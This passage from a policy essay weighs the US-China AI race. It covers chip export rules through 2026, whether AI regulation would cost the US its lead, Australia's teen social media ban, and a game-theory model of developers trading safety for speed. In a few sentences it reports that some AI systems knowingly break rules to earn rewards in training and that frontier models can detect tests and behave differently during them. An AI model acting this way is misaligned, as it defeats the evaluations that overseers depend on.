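The two views depend on different forecasts of how soon AGI will arrive. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong." If he is right, a Chinese laboratory with more chips is an ordinary competitor. But if one country develops superintelligence, as Aschenbrenner expects, market share in 2026 will matter little.

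They also disagree about China's chip industry. Export controls give Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy domestic chips, which helps Chinese chipmakers improve. But Beijing wanted self-sufficiency anyway, and Chinese companies that buy American chips in the meantime can train better models. The case for selling to China is therefore strongest if the sales slow its chipmakers. Selling to allies doesn't raise this problem unless the chips end up in Chinese hands.

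Neither view settles how strictly to regulate American developers. Biden combined chip controls with reporting requirements at home, while Aschenbrenner envisioned combining them with a government takeover. Trump has paired exports with opposition to state laws. But a country could also sell its technology widely while requiring strict safety tests, which might make foreign buyers trust the technology more.

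### The chip rules in late 2026

Trump's policy has moved between the two views. In April 2025 his administration halted sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to meet the export limits, and three months later it allowed the sales again, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

The larger change began in December 2025, when Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much more powerful chip one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell line. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse licenses for the H200 and similar chips, and began judging each application separately. *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) gave the purpose of the sales as "to strengthen national security," which had also been the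 department's justification for banning such chips.

Under the arrangement, the chips passed through the United States so the government could collect a 25 percent tariff. The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, lists Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance among ten approved buyers. The United States was willing to let ByteDance buy powerful AI chips just after forcing it to give up control of TikTok's American business.

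Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied for months for chip sales to China. He said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country," as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

Beijing was less eager to buy than supporters of the adoption view assumed. It restricted imports of the H200 to reduce China's dependence on American technology, although Chinese companies needed more computing power. By November, about 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained only about 10,000. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October, then stopped shipping them without saying why.

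This episode weakens the argument that chip sales would keep China dependent, because China's government foresaw the dependence and rejected it. It doesn't show that denying chips would have worked better. The government was itself blocking much of the supply, presumably because it expected domestic chips to fill the gap.

A stricter rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. Chinese companies had been able to avoid the limits on imports by renting American chips in other countries' data centers. Exporters now need a license if they know that a data center anywhere in the world will supply significant computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance,"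 which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. About 760 H200 chips would reach it.

The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The department issued the rule without first asking for public comment, days after Huang resigned over a scandal involving a Chinese business associate (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

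The same document repealed Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, so it loosened controls on most of the world while tightening them on China. In the accompanying statement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the department committed both to promoting American technology worldwide and to keeping sensitive technology from threatening national security.

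In early December, the United States still considered H200 sales to China case by case and kept more powerful chips, such as Blackwell, out of China. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that leaders of both chambers had agreed to add three export bills to the annual defense act. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban Blackwell sales to China by law for at least 18 months, so that Trump could not approve them as he had approved H200 sales.

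### How far industry created the story

Critics argue that companies built up the idea of a race with China because it was useful to them. The AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) describes how the idea grew from a "sporadic talking point" into an established position, helped by bodies that brought together technology executives and security officials. Its main example is the move from Schmidt's public commission to his private organization, which kept the same leaders and goals.

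Some of the evidence weakens the claim that the US is racing China to build AGI. Transformer cites a *New Yorker* report that Sam Altman, later OpenAI's chief executive, told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Transformer also argues that China's main national AI strategy focuses on spreading AI through the economy and doesn't mention AGI, although the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba have said they are pursuing it.

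But companies disagreed about export controls. Nvidia called them "misguided" and Anthropic wanted them tightened, so the government could not simply follow the industry. The 2021 commission had ties to industry, but it also warned that the concentration of AI in a few large companies threatened American competitiveness. Several of the officials behind the 2022 controls came from research organizations rather than technology companies, including Jason Matheny, who had studied risks to human survival at Oxford. The research organizations' funding was not neutral either. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, paid for work at two of the organizations that influenced Biden's policy. The foundation, since renamed, is also Transformer's main funder.

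Promotion by companies also cannot explain why the idea of a race with China caught on for AI, because Facebook and its allies had spent years making a similar argument about social media with much less success.

### Why AI took the frame when social media did not

Frontier AI differs from social media most clearly in its direct military and cyber uses. Facebook's defenders had no comparable uses to cite. To justify the November 2026 rule, the Commerce Department wrote that advanced models could help a rival develop weapons of mass destruction, spy through computer networks and disrupt them.

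AI also depends on advanced chips, which are scarce. A few companies design the best ones, TSMC makes most of them, and all of these companies depend on equipment from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. This gives Washington a way to slow China, so officials can turn the idea of a race into policy. Social media companies depend mainly on having many users, which Washington could not withhold from China. China had blocked Facebook since 2009 and developed its own services.

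Test scores make it easy to say which country is ahead in AI. After R1, commentators could estimate China's lag in months by comparing its models' scores with those of American models. No comparable test ranks Instagram against the Chinese app WeChat, and download figures measure popularity, not a country's power. Test scores favor the first-to-build view because they measure what the best models can do, not how many people or businesses use them. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told Transformer that Chinese developers are competing on efficiency, adoption and uses in the physical world, which a ranking by test scores largely misses.

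The government is also an important customer for AI. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The data company Scale AI won a $249 million defense contract in 2022, and its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, warned a House subcommittee that China was outspending the United States on AI. Contractors like Scale have a commercial reason to stress the threat, but military officers who rely on their products also have reason to worry about delays. Social media companies, by contrast, earn their money from advertisers, and the armed forces would lose little if Congress made Instagram redesign its feed.

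Timing may also have helped. Facebook grew while American leaders still hoped that trade would make China more liberal, but by the time ChatGPT was released, both parties saw China as a rival. However, attitudes had already changed when Congress debated the antitrust bills of 2021 and 2022, and the China argument probably did not decide the fate of those bills. Hostility to China was therefore not enough without a technology that officials believed could change the balance of power.

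The Commerce Department drew much the same distinction in its November rule, which exempted the recommendation systems of online retailers and social media companies because these "do not pose the same national security threat." A Chinese company can therefore rent American chips abroad to recommend videos to its users without the new license, but it needs the license to train a frontier model.

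## The argument that regulation would lose the race, premise by premise

According to the race argument, strict regulation of frontier AI would let China overtake the United States. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice." Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, sums up its advice to governments as "win first, tidy up later." The conclusion follows only if four things are true:

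1. China is trying to win a contest over AI, or would at least keep going if the United States slowed down.
2. A lead in AI lasts a long time, or is decisive even if it is short.
3. Regulation slows American developers enough to matter.
4. The lost time is worth more to the country's security than the risk that regulation removes.

Someone who gives each of the four premises a 70 percent chance of being true, and treats them as independent, should put the chance that all four are true at only about 24 percent. But a supporter can answer that defeat would be so terrible that 24 percent is more than enough reason to oppose regulation. The strongest form of the race argument is therefore about expected harm, and it depends on the size of each effect as well as on whether the effect exists.

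### China's aims

Chinese leaders describe AI as a contest. Abiri quotes Xi Jinping telling the Politburo in 2018 that China must take "the high ground" in core AI technologies. In April 2025 Xi called AI a "strategic technology," but also wanted its development to be "strongly oriented toward applications."

China's plans have the same emphasis. In August 2025 the State Council published an "AI Plus" plan, which aims to raise the use of AI applications above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030 in fields such as industry, science and public services. That October the Communist Party's leadership endorsed AI Plus in its proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan, and called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other technologies that China has trouble making on its own. Neither document sets a target for building superintelligence.

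China also spends much less than the United States. Abiri cites 2024 private AI investment of $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China, and an estimate that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China. The investment figures leave out government money and what large companies spend from their own revenue. Alibaba alone promised in 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years.

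Some Chinese companies have larger ambitions than their government has announced. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described superintelligence as the eventual goal. Yet most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, explains that wide use of these models leads to improvements, which attract more users. Publishing weights is a sensible way to win customers, but a government that expected one model to decide the balance of power would probably not let companies give their best ones away. Such a government would also be unlikely to hold up imports of powerful American chips, as Beijing did in 2026.

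Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* calls China's strategy "fast follow." In this account, China accepts that its models will be a year or two behind while it learns to make better chips. Meanwhile, it tries to get ahead in using AI, for example in factories, robots and drones.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see neither the public statements nor the secrecy they would expect if it were. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, who concluded that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors."

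Defenders of the race argument can reply that outsiders know little about what Chinese leaders say in private, which Abiri concedes. In "Situational Awareness," Leopold Aschenbrenner expected the contest to look very different once the Communist Party mobilized for AGI. By then it might be too late for the United States to make up lost time.

The evidence supports the weaker version of the premise. China is building capable AI and would probably continue if American developers paused. That is enough for a delay to put the United States at a disadvantage, but it does not show that China is racing to reach a particular endpoint first.

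### The size of the American lead

Some estimates express the American lead as a percentage. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford University's AI Index found that the gap had "effectively closed," with Anthropic's best model only 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3 percent.

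These percentages are hard to interpret. Abiri relies on earlier Stanford figures, in which the American lead shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. These figures come from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. The best models then scored around 1,400 on its scale, so a 1.7 percent lead meant that users preferred the American model about 53 times in 100. Users' preferences are weak evidence of which country's models are better at breaking into computer networks.

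Estimates of the gap in months are more useful for judging the effect of a delay. The research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, within a range of four to 14. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and placed it about eight months behind the frontier.

Three months later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which seemed to contradict these estimates. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that Arena ranked it above Anthropic's Fable 5 at designing web pages and level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on text. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had "caught up," according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

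*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American governments, found a larger gap in cyberattack skill, which matters most to security agencies. It found K3 "significantly below" the newest frontier models. By late November the news was bad for China again. Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that export controls and a crackdown on copying could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind.

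A lead of six to eight months is a reasonable estimate for general ability. It is probably shorter for everyday chat and longer for hacking. These comparisons cover only released models, so a laboratory that holds back its best model could be further ahead than it appears.

### Copying

A developer can stay close behind the leader through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The new model gains much of the original's skill, and its developer doesn't have to work out how to create that skill from scratch. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its models. According to Arbel and Tokson, DeepSeek's V3 model repeatedly identified itself as ChatGPT.

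A company that depends on distillation will always be behind the laboratory it copies, because outsiders can't query a model before the laboratory gives them access to it. This also makes a rule that delays releases less damaging to the leader. If testing holds back an American model for a month, its imitators must wait too.

Ideas spread even when companies try to keep them secret. OpenAI did not explain how it built o1, its first reasoning model, but the release showed that letting a model work through a problem at length before answering could greatly improve results. According to Arbel and Tokson, competitors then assigned researchers to a method they knew could work, which helps explain how DeepSeek followed so soon with R1. Imitation also gets cheaper. Abiri cites an estimate that matching GPT-3's performance cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 two years later.

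Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that a few countries have kept their lead in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making equipment for decades, because both depend on factories and practical skills that are hard to copy. They expect AI to spread faster. But frontier AI also needs enormous numbers of advanced chips, so part of the American lead depends on factories too.

Even a lasting lead might not matter much. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Alexander uses electricity as an example. Thomas Edison became rich, but every developed country has electricity, and the United States gained no special power by being first. If AI is like electricity, losing a month or even a year would cost some companies money without endangering the country.

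### Whether a small lead could become decisive

Defenders of the race argument reply that AI, unlike electricity, could soon do the research that improves it. This reasoning underlies the dominance doctrine that Amadori and colleagues describe, in which whoever automates AI research first moves further ahead of its rivals.

A lead of months could matter because automated research might speed up progress. If it made progress ten times faster, a country six months ahead would be ahead by the equivalent of five years' progress at the old pace. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of that length could be the difference between AI that roughly matches people and AI that far surpasses them. Ó hÉigeartaigh, although a critic of the race story, also considers it plausible that at some point the leader could keep its advantage indefinitely.

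Arbel and Tokson do not expect such a runaway lead. In most technologies, each improvement is harder to find than the last. Language models have improved steadily only because developers kept multiplying the computing power they use, so even automated researchers would have to wait for chips and electricity. China builds power plants quickly. If returns diminish, a Chinese laboratory that automated its research six months after an American one would soon catch up.

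This reply shows why progress might not accelerate forever, but even a temporary lead can be dangerous if it lasts long enough for the leader to do something irreversible. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI coding agents already play a crucial role in building AI, so the process may have begun. However, the leader might not be able to turn better AI into military victory. Arbel and Tokson note that many of China's nuclear weapons are not connected to networks that an AI could attack, and that the only lasting way to "win" would be to conquer or permanently disable China.

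This is the hardest of the four premises to judge. Past gaps are weak evidence of what would happen after AI takes over most AI research, because that has never happened. Whether someone can treat a lost month as an ordinary business setback depends on how likely and how near they think such a takeoff is.

### How much regulation slows developers

Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing on AI in May 2025, said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations." In Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance had warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Neither said how long a particular rule would delay AI development.

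Alexander roughly estimated the cost of the main American safety bills of 2025, which would have companies test their models for dangerous abilities and publish their safety policies. He put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run such tests, at $5 million and $15 million. Allowing for higher salaries at a large company, he assumed the tests would cost $25 million. He expected training GPT-6 to cost at least $25 billion, so the tests would add at most 0.1 percent. People who worked at AI laboratories told him that complexity, staffing and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested about 1 percent. Wilson (2024), in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, had also argued that testing was too cheap to slow innovation.

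Alexander allowed another 1 percent for the next set of rules. He considers a tenfold advantage in computing power worth one to two years. By that estimate, a rule that raises the cost of computing by 2 percent delays a developer by about three to six days, and a 10 percent increase delays it by two weeks to a month.

The Strange Loop Canon blog post *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* objected that a company cannot keep safety work separate from everything else. Engineers have to answer the testers' questions, and managers have to coordinate the results with the launch, so the whole organization works more slowly. This "coordination friction" does not appear in a testing budget. Alexander's figure of 1 percent allows for some of this friction, but the figure comes from informal conversations, and nobody has measured the friction inside a frontier laboratory.

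Cruz and David Sacks could also reply that the danger comes from rules accumulating. A single test might take a week, but audits, lawsuits and dozens of state laws could follow. If ten rules each raised the cost of computing by 10 percent, the combined increase would be about 160 percent, and on Alexander's scale the country would lose five to ten months, roughly the whole American lead. This is a good reason to consider the combined burden of all the rules, but it gives little reason to reject a rule whose burden is small.

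Rules that make companies wait can delay them more than these budgets imply, because a company cannot shorten a waiting period by spending more. Abiri, citing Ó hÉigeartaigh, reports that Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, for about six months in 2023 while they completed a security assessment. Approvals soon became faster, and eleven companies had received them within a month of new rules taking effect that August.

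The delay also did less damage to China's position than its length suggests. Chinese models closed most of their gap on Arena over the next year and a half. Regulators had delayed Baidu's public launch, but the company could still train its next model. A limit on training would be a bigger handicap.

Abiri also argues that good regulation can speed up innovation. In one of his examples, a British program that lets financial companies test new products under supervision cut their approval time by 40 percent. In another, American drug regulators reduced their median review time from 26.6 months to 9.9 months after Congress gave them more money and set deadlines.

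These examples show that regulators can become faster, but they do not show that a regulated industry moves faster than an unregulated one. The improved drug review still takes longer than the average American lead in AI. Abiri also cites a survey in which investors wanted clearer rules, but it was about digital assets such as cryptocurrency. He acknowledges that bad regulation has costs. By one estimate he cites, the American banking law of 2010 added more than $50 billion a year to banks' expenses, and small banks suffered most.

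Which companies a rule covers can matter as much as how strict it is. Alexander supports safety rules for the largest developers, but thinks Colorado's original law on AI discrimination was a greater threat to American competitiveness than those rules because it applied to schools, hospitals and small businesses that merely use AI. If China hopes to win by using AI more widely, such a law affects the part of the race where China is strongest.

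The evidence suggests that disclosure and testing rules like those of 2025 would delay American AI developers by days or weeks. A licensing system with long reviews could delay them by months, and a pause by the United States alone would delay them for as long as it lasted. Vance's warning that Americans could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." was about a pause, so it is a poor argument against a two-week test.

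### What the lost time is worth

Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, stated the last premise when he said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment," as Arbel and Tokson quote him. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals people intend it to have.

The case for speed is clearest in cybersecurity. Suppose an American model can find flaws in widely used software, and the best Chinese model will be able to do the same in six months. American companies have those six months to repair the flaws before Chinese hackers can find them as easily. If a rule shortens that time by a month, some systems will still be vulnerable when the hackers get the Chinese model.

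But a rule need not take that month away from defenders. The government and software companies could use a new model to find and repair flaws while testers examine it before its public release. Releasing the model immediately would also help criminals, who may find it easier to attack one hospital than defenders find it to repair thousands. Tests can reveal whether a model could help with such attacks in time for the developer to add safeguards. This is one reason Abiri thinks deregulation in the name of security leaves a country less secure.

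Loss of control is a different danger, in which developers cannot stop an AI system from pursuing goals they did not intend. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that AI would seek power by 2043. They also report that some current systems knowingly break rules to earn rewards during training. The chance of a catastrophe is very uncertain, and experts disagree about whether people would notice the problem in time.

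The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen rejects this fear. In "Why AI Will Save the World" (2023), he argued that AI is computer code with no will of its own, and that the greatest risk is Chinese dominance. If he is right, testing for loss of control takes time and brings no benefit. His argument is weaker against the systems that Rendall and colleagues describe, because a program can break a rule in pursuit of the goal it learned in training without having a will or feelings. It also does not address the dangers of cyberattacks and biological weapons, which would come from people misusing the code.

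A better objection to testing is that it may not work. Frontier models can often detect when they are being tested, and some behave differently when they do. A test that a model can detect takes just as long but removes less risk than its supporters hope.

Aschenbrenner accepted that superintelligence could be dangerous and still wanted the United States to race. He argued that a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it by spending extra months on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that the Trump administration has shown little interest in doing so. Aschenbrenner's reasoning supports a testing rule, because being ahead has a safety benefit only if a country uses some of its lead for safety, and a testing rule is one way to do that.

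The prospect of a decisive lead could also start a war. According to Rendall and colleagues, a state that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage might attack first, especially if it could see the rival's AI improving rapidly. They think political leaders may be too skeptical of superintelligence to attack, and that a nuclear-armed rival would be hard to attack. Still, racing carries a risk of war even if the racer wins, which reduces the benefit of a decisive month.

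### An invented example: a one-month testing rule

This example is invented to show how the premises fit together. An American laboratory is six months ahead of its Chinese rival. Congress is considering a rule that would require safety tests and delay the laboratory by one month. The rule is worth having if

*r* × *A* > *p* × *L* + *C*

where:

- *r* is the reduction in the chance of a catastrophic accident,
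- *A* is the harm such an accident would do,
- *p* is the chance that the lost month is decisive, meaning that China wins only because of the rule,
- *L* is the harm done if China wins, and
- *C* is the ordinary cost of the rule, such as testers' salaries and later sales.

The ordinary cost is small enough compared with a catastrophe to ignore here. If an accident and a Chinese victory would be equally bad, the rule breaks even when *r* equals *p*. A test that lowers the chance of an accident from 3 percent to 2 percent is then worth a month's delay if the chance that the month decides the race is below 1 percent.

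Losing a month would be decisive only if there is a threshold that gives a decisive advantage to whoever crosses it first, and China is less than a month behind when the American laboratory would have crossed it. Nobody can know the exact lead in advance, so suppose it is equally likely to be anything from zero to 12 months, with an average of six. The chance that it is under one month is then 1 in 12. If the chance that a decisive threshold exists is 12 percent, the chance that the lost month is decisive is 1 percent.

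The table gives the smallest reduction in accident risk, in percentage points, that would justify the rule.

| Chance that a decisive threshold exists | China winning is half as bad as an accident | Equally bad | Twice as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 12% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 4.2 | 8.3 |

Someone like Aschenbrenner, who takes a decisive threshold very seriously, might choose the bottom row. If the harms are equal, the test must remove 4.2 points of risk. No test could remove that much if the whole risk of an accident were only 3 percent, so this person should oppose the rule unless accidents are more likely than that. Arbel and Tokson, who doubt that a finish line exists, would choose a chance below 5 percent and accept a test that removes very little risk. They and Aschenbrenner could agree about how dangerous AI is and how long the test takes, and still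 disagree about the rule.

The estimate also depends on how far behind China is. In Epoch AI's data, the gap never fell below four months. If that pattern continued, the chance that a one-month delay would change who came first would be close to zero. If Fedasiuk was right about Kimi K3, China might be only weeks behind, and the chance could be several times higher than in the table. Distillation lowers the chance, because delaying a release also delays the rival that is copying it.

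Some people who believe in a decisive advantage think the length of the lead matters, as well as who comes first. For them, the relevant probability is that a six-month lead would be enough to secure the advantage but a five-month lead would be too short. The rest of the calculation is the same.

### The same example for a social media rule

Now suppose Congress considers a rule that would turn off autoplay and late-night notifications for users under 16, and that redesigning Instagram to comply would delay its other new features by one month. The benefit is better sleep and less compulsive use among teenagers. The drawbacks include extra work for engineers, lost advertising revenue and less choice for teenagers who like autoplay and late-night notifications. A court might also find that the rule restricts speech.

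For social media regulation, *p* × *L*, the chance that the lost month is decisive multiplied by the harm of losing to China, is practically zero. No level of skill at recommending videos would let the first country to reach it disable another's defenses, so *p* is practically zero. Congress would only have to compare the benefit to teenagers with the ordinary costs, as it does when it regulates cars or toys.

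A social media rule would apply to every service that American teenagers use, including TikTok, so a Chinese competitor would gain nothing from it in the United States. This answers an argument Meta could make, that teenagers would move to TikTok. An American testing rule for AI, however, cannot apply to a model that a Chinese laboratory trains in China for the Chinese army.

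## How rivalry changes the case for holding back

A country that limits social media gets most of the benefit of doing so even if no other country does the same, because the harms fall on its own people and it can regulate the services they use. With frontier AI, a country can also be harmed by a model that a rival builds. The value of its own restraint (deliberately limiting the building or release of a technology) therefore depends partly on what the rival does.

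### Australia's under-16 account ban

On December 10, 2025, Australia became the first country to ban children under 16 from holding accounts on major social media platforms. The ban covers ten services, including Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. According to ABC News' *The UK is banning children's social media use* (2026), a company that doesn't take reasonable steps to remove the accounts risks a fine of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars, about $35 million.

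Australia did not need other countries to act with it. If its law helps a 14-year-old in Sydney sleep, it does so whether or not Japan has a similar law. A teenager who quits Instagram on her own loses touch with the friends who stay, so she needs them to quit too, and nearly all of them live under the same law. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, found some sign that a shared restriction eases this problem. After three months, the share of children who felt they were missing out by not having social media had fallen from 43.3 to 36.3 percent.

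In other respects the early results are modest. Companies removed access to about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December, according to eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*, but many children kept an account or opened a new one. In the regulator's survey, the share of under-16s with an account fell only from 52.4 to 42.1 percent by March, and the share who used a platform, with or without an account, fell from 85.9 to 81.5 percent. Purnell (2026) reported in *Australia sees teenagers return to social media despite world’s first usage ban* that 26 percent of children aged 13 to 15 were on TikTok by July, one percentage point below the rate before the ban.

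Foreign competition does not explain these results. eSafety's report attributes them mainly to the platforms' weak age checks. *The World's Growing Patchwork of Age Bans and What It Reveals* (Perrino, 2026) cites government research in which only 7 percent of Australian children said they got around the ban with a VPN, software that can make a user appear to be in another country. Children had easier methods, such as borrowing a relative's account. Australia can demand better age checks on its own, and in June 2026 its prime minister promised to strengthen the law (*Australia plans to strengthen laws banning children from social media*, ABC News, 2026).

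By October 2026, according to Perrino, more than 60 countries were formally exploring restrictions and seven had bans in force. Many governments prefer rules on design to a full ban. Brazil, for example, requires under-16s to link their accounts to a guardian's and forbids infinite scrolling and autoplay. Estonia, Mexico and South Africa have ruled out or oppose a full ban, but this doesn't weaken the rules in Brazil or Australia.

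Other countries can still help with enforcement. Malaysia postponed its ban from June 2026 to January 2027 after companies declined to check government identity documents as required. Companies would find it harder to refuse a dozen governments at once, and they can reuse an age check built for one of them.

Australia also had an easier choice than the United States, because nearly all the companies it restricted are foreign. Congress would be restricting American companies, which could argue that the country should protect its leading firms against foreign rivals. But a rule about American teenagers' accounts would leave Meta free to compete as before everywhere else.

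### What a country gains by acting alone on AI

Some AI rules work like Australia's ban. If a state makes chatbot companies stop their products from encouraging teenagers to hurt themselves, teenagers there are safer whatever China does. But one country's rules protect its people less well against dangers that cross borders. A criminal can use a Chinese model instead of an American one to attack an American hospital, and a system that escaped its developers' control in one country could do harm in every other.

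Suppose one American and one Chinese laboratory each have a 2 percent chance of causing a worldwide catastrophe, so the total risk is about 4 percent. An American rule that halves the American laboratory's risk would reduce the total to about 3 percent. If China adopted the same rule, the total would fall to about 2 percent. Acting alone therefore gives the United States half the benefit of acting together.

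This calculation assumes that the Chinese laboratory does not react. If it saw a chance to win and cut its own testing until its risk reached 3 percent, the total risk would return to 4 percent. If it felt less pressure and tested more, the American rule would lower the total risk further than the calculation suggests.

### A model of a race between developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of how rivals react to each other. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.

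Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability *c* minus its safety level *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Once a team has won, the other teams' safety levels make no difference, because only the first AI counts.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward the rival. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, *μ*, determines how much ability matters compared with skimping on safety. When *μ* is high, a team gains little by skimping.

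Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. Suppose two teams have *μ* = 1 and an enmity of 1, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. Both begin with complete safety and an even chance of winning.

If one team lowers its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by about one point. Winning is worth 1 and losing 0, so the team gains 0.01. The cut also adds a one-point risk of disaster in the half of cases that the team would have won anyway, which subtracts 0.005. The team still comes out ahead, and the other team reasons the same way. They stop at a safety level of 0.5, where a win is worth only half as much and the next cut would add and subtract 0.005.

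The general formula for this case is *s* = *μ* / (*en*), up to a maximum of 1, where *n* is the number of teams. Here it gives 1 / (1 × 2) = 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it would be 80 percent. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, taking the first shortcut brings a team no net benefit, so both teams keep complete safety and the risk is zero.

The risk also depends on what the teams know. The table shows the chance of disaster for two teams with *μ* = 1, calculated using the paper's formulas.

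| What the teams know | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% |

In both columns, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor each other's. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to make up for it. When both teams know both capabilities, the leader lowers its safety to its lead divided by the enmity, the highest level at which the second team has no reason to undercut it. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.1, the leader wins with a safety of 0.1, and the risk of disaster is 90 percent.

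Armstrong and colleagues did not consider a law that binds only one team, but their assumptions determine its effect. Suppose an American law requires complete safety and the Chinese team knows this. As in the first example, enmity is 1 and neither team knows its own or its rival's capability. The Chinese team now expects to win more often, so it has more to lose from a disaster, and its best choice is a safety level of about 0.82. It wins two times in three, and the risk of disaster falls from 50 percent to about 12 percent. The American team's chance of being first with a safe AI rises from 25 to 33 percent, because half of its wins would otherwise have ended in disaster and now none do.

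The result is less welcome to Americans if shortcuts matter far more than ability. With *μ* = 0.1, the same law lowers the risk of disaster from 95 percent to about 9 percent, but the Chinese team wins 99 times in 100. Officials who thought a Chinese victory as bad as a disaster would reject the law in this case but accept it in the first. Their choice therefore depends on how much speed a developer gains by skimping on safety, as well as on their hostility to China.

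These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure *μ* or *e* for real laboratories. In the model, every team has the same enmity and chooses its level of safety only once. The model also assumes that the first AI decides everything and that every precaution slows its developer, although some precautions make a product more useful. Only the winner can cause a disaster, so the model leaves out criminals who misuse the second-best AI.

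In 2013 the three researchers thought real teams effectively didn't know their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers now have test scores and can try one another's products, so their situation is closer to the more dangerous rows of the table. Secrecy is a poor remedy, as the paper acknowledges, because it makes it harder for rivals to trust each other and reach agreements.

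### How a race claim can start a race

Enmity results partly from what governments say and do. It can grow out of the security dilemma, in which one state mistakes another's precautions for preparations to attack. AI makes such mistakes more likely. Rendall and colleagues point out that governments can't count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. A data center that trains a medical model can also train one that breaks into networks. A government that can't tell what its rival is building has to rely more on what the rival says it intends.

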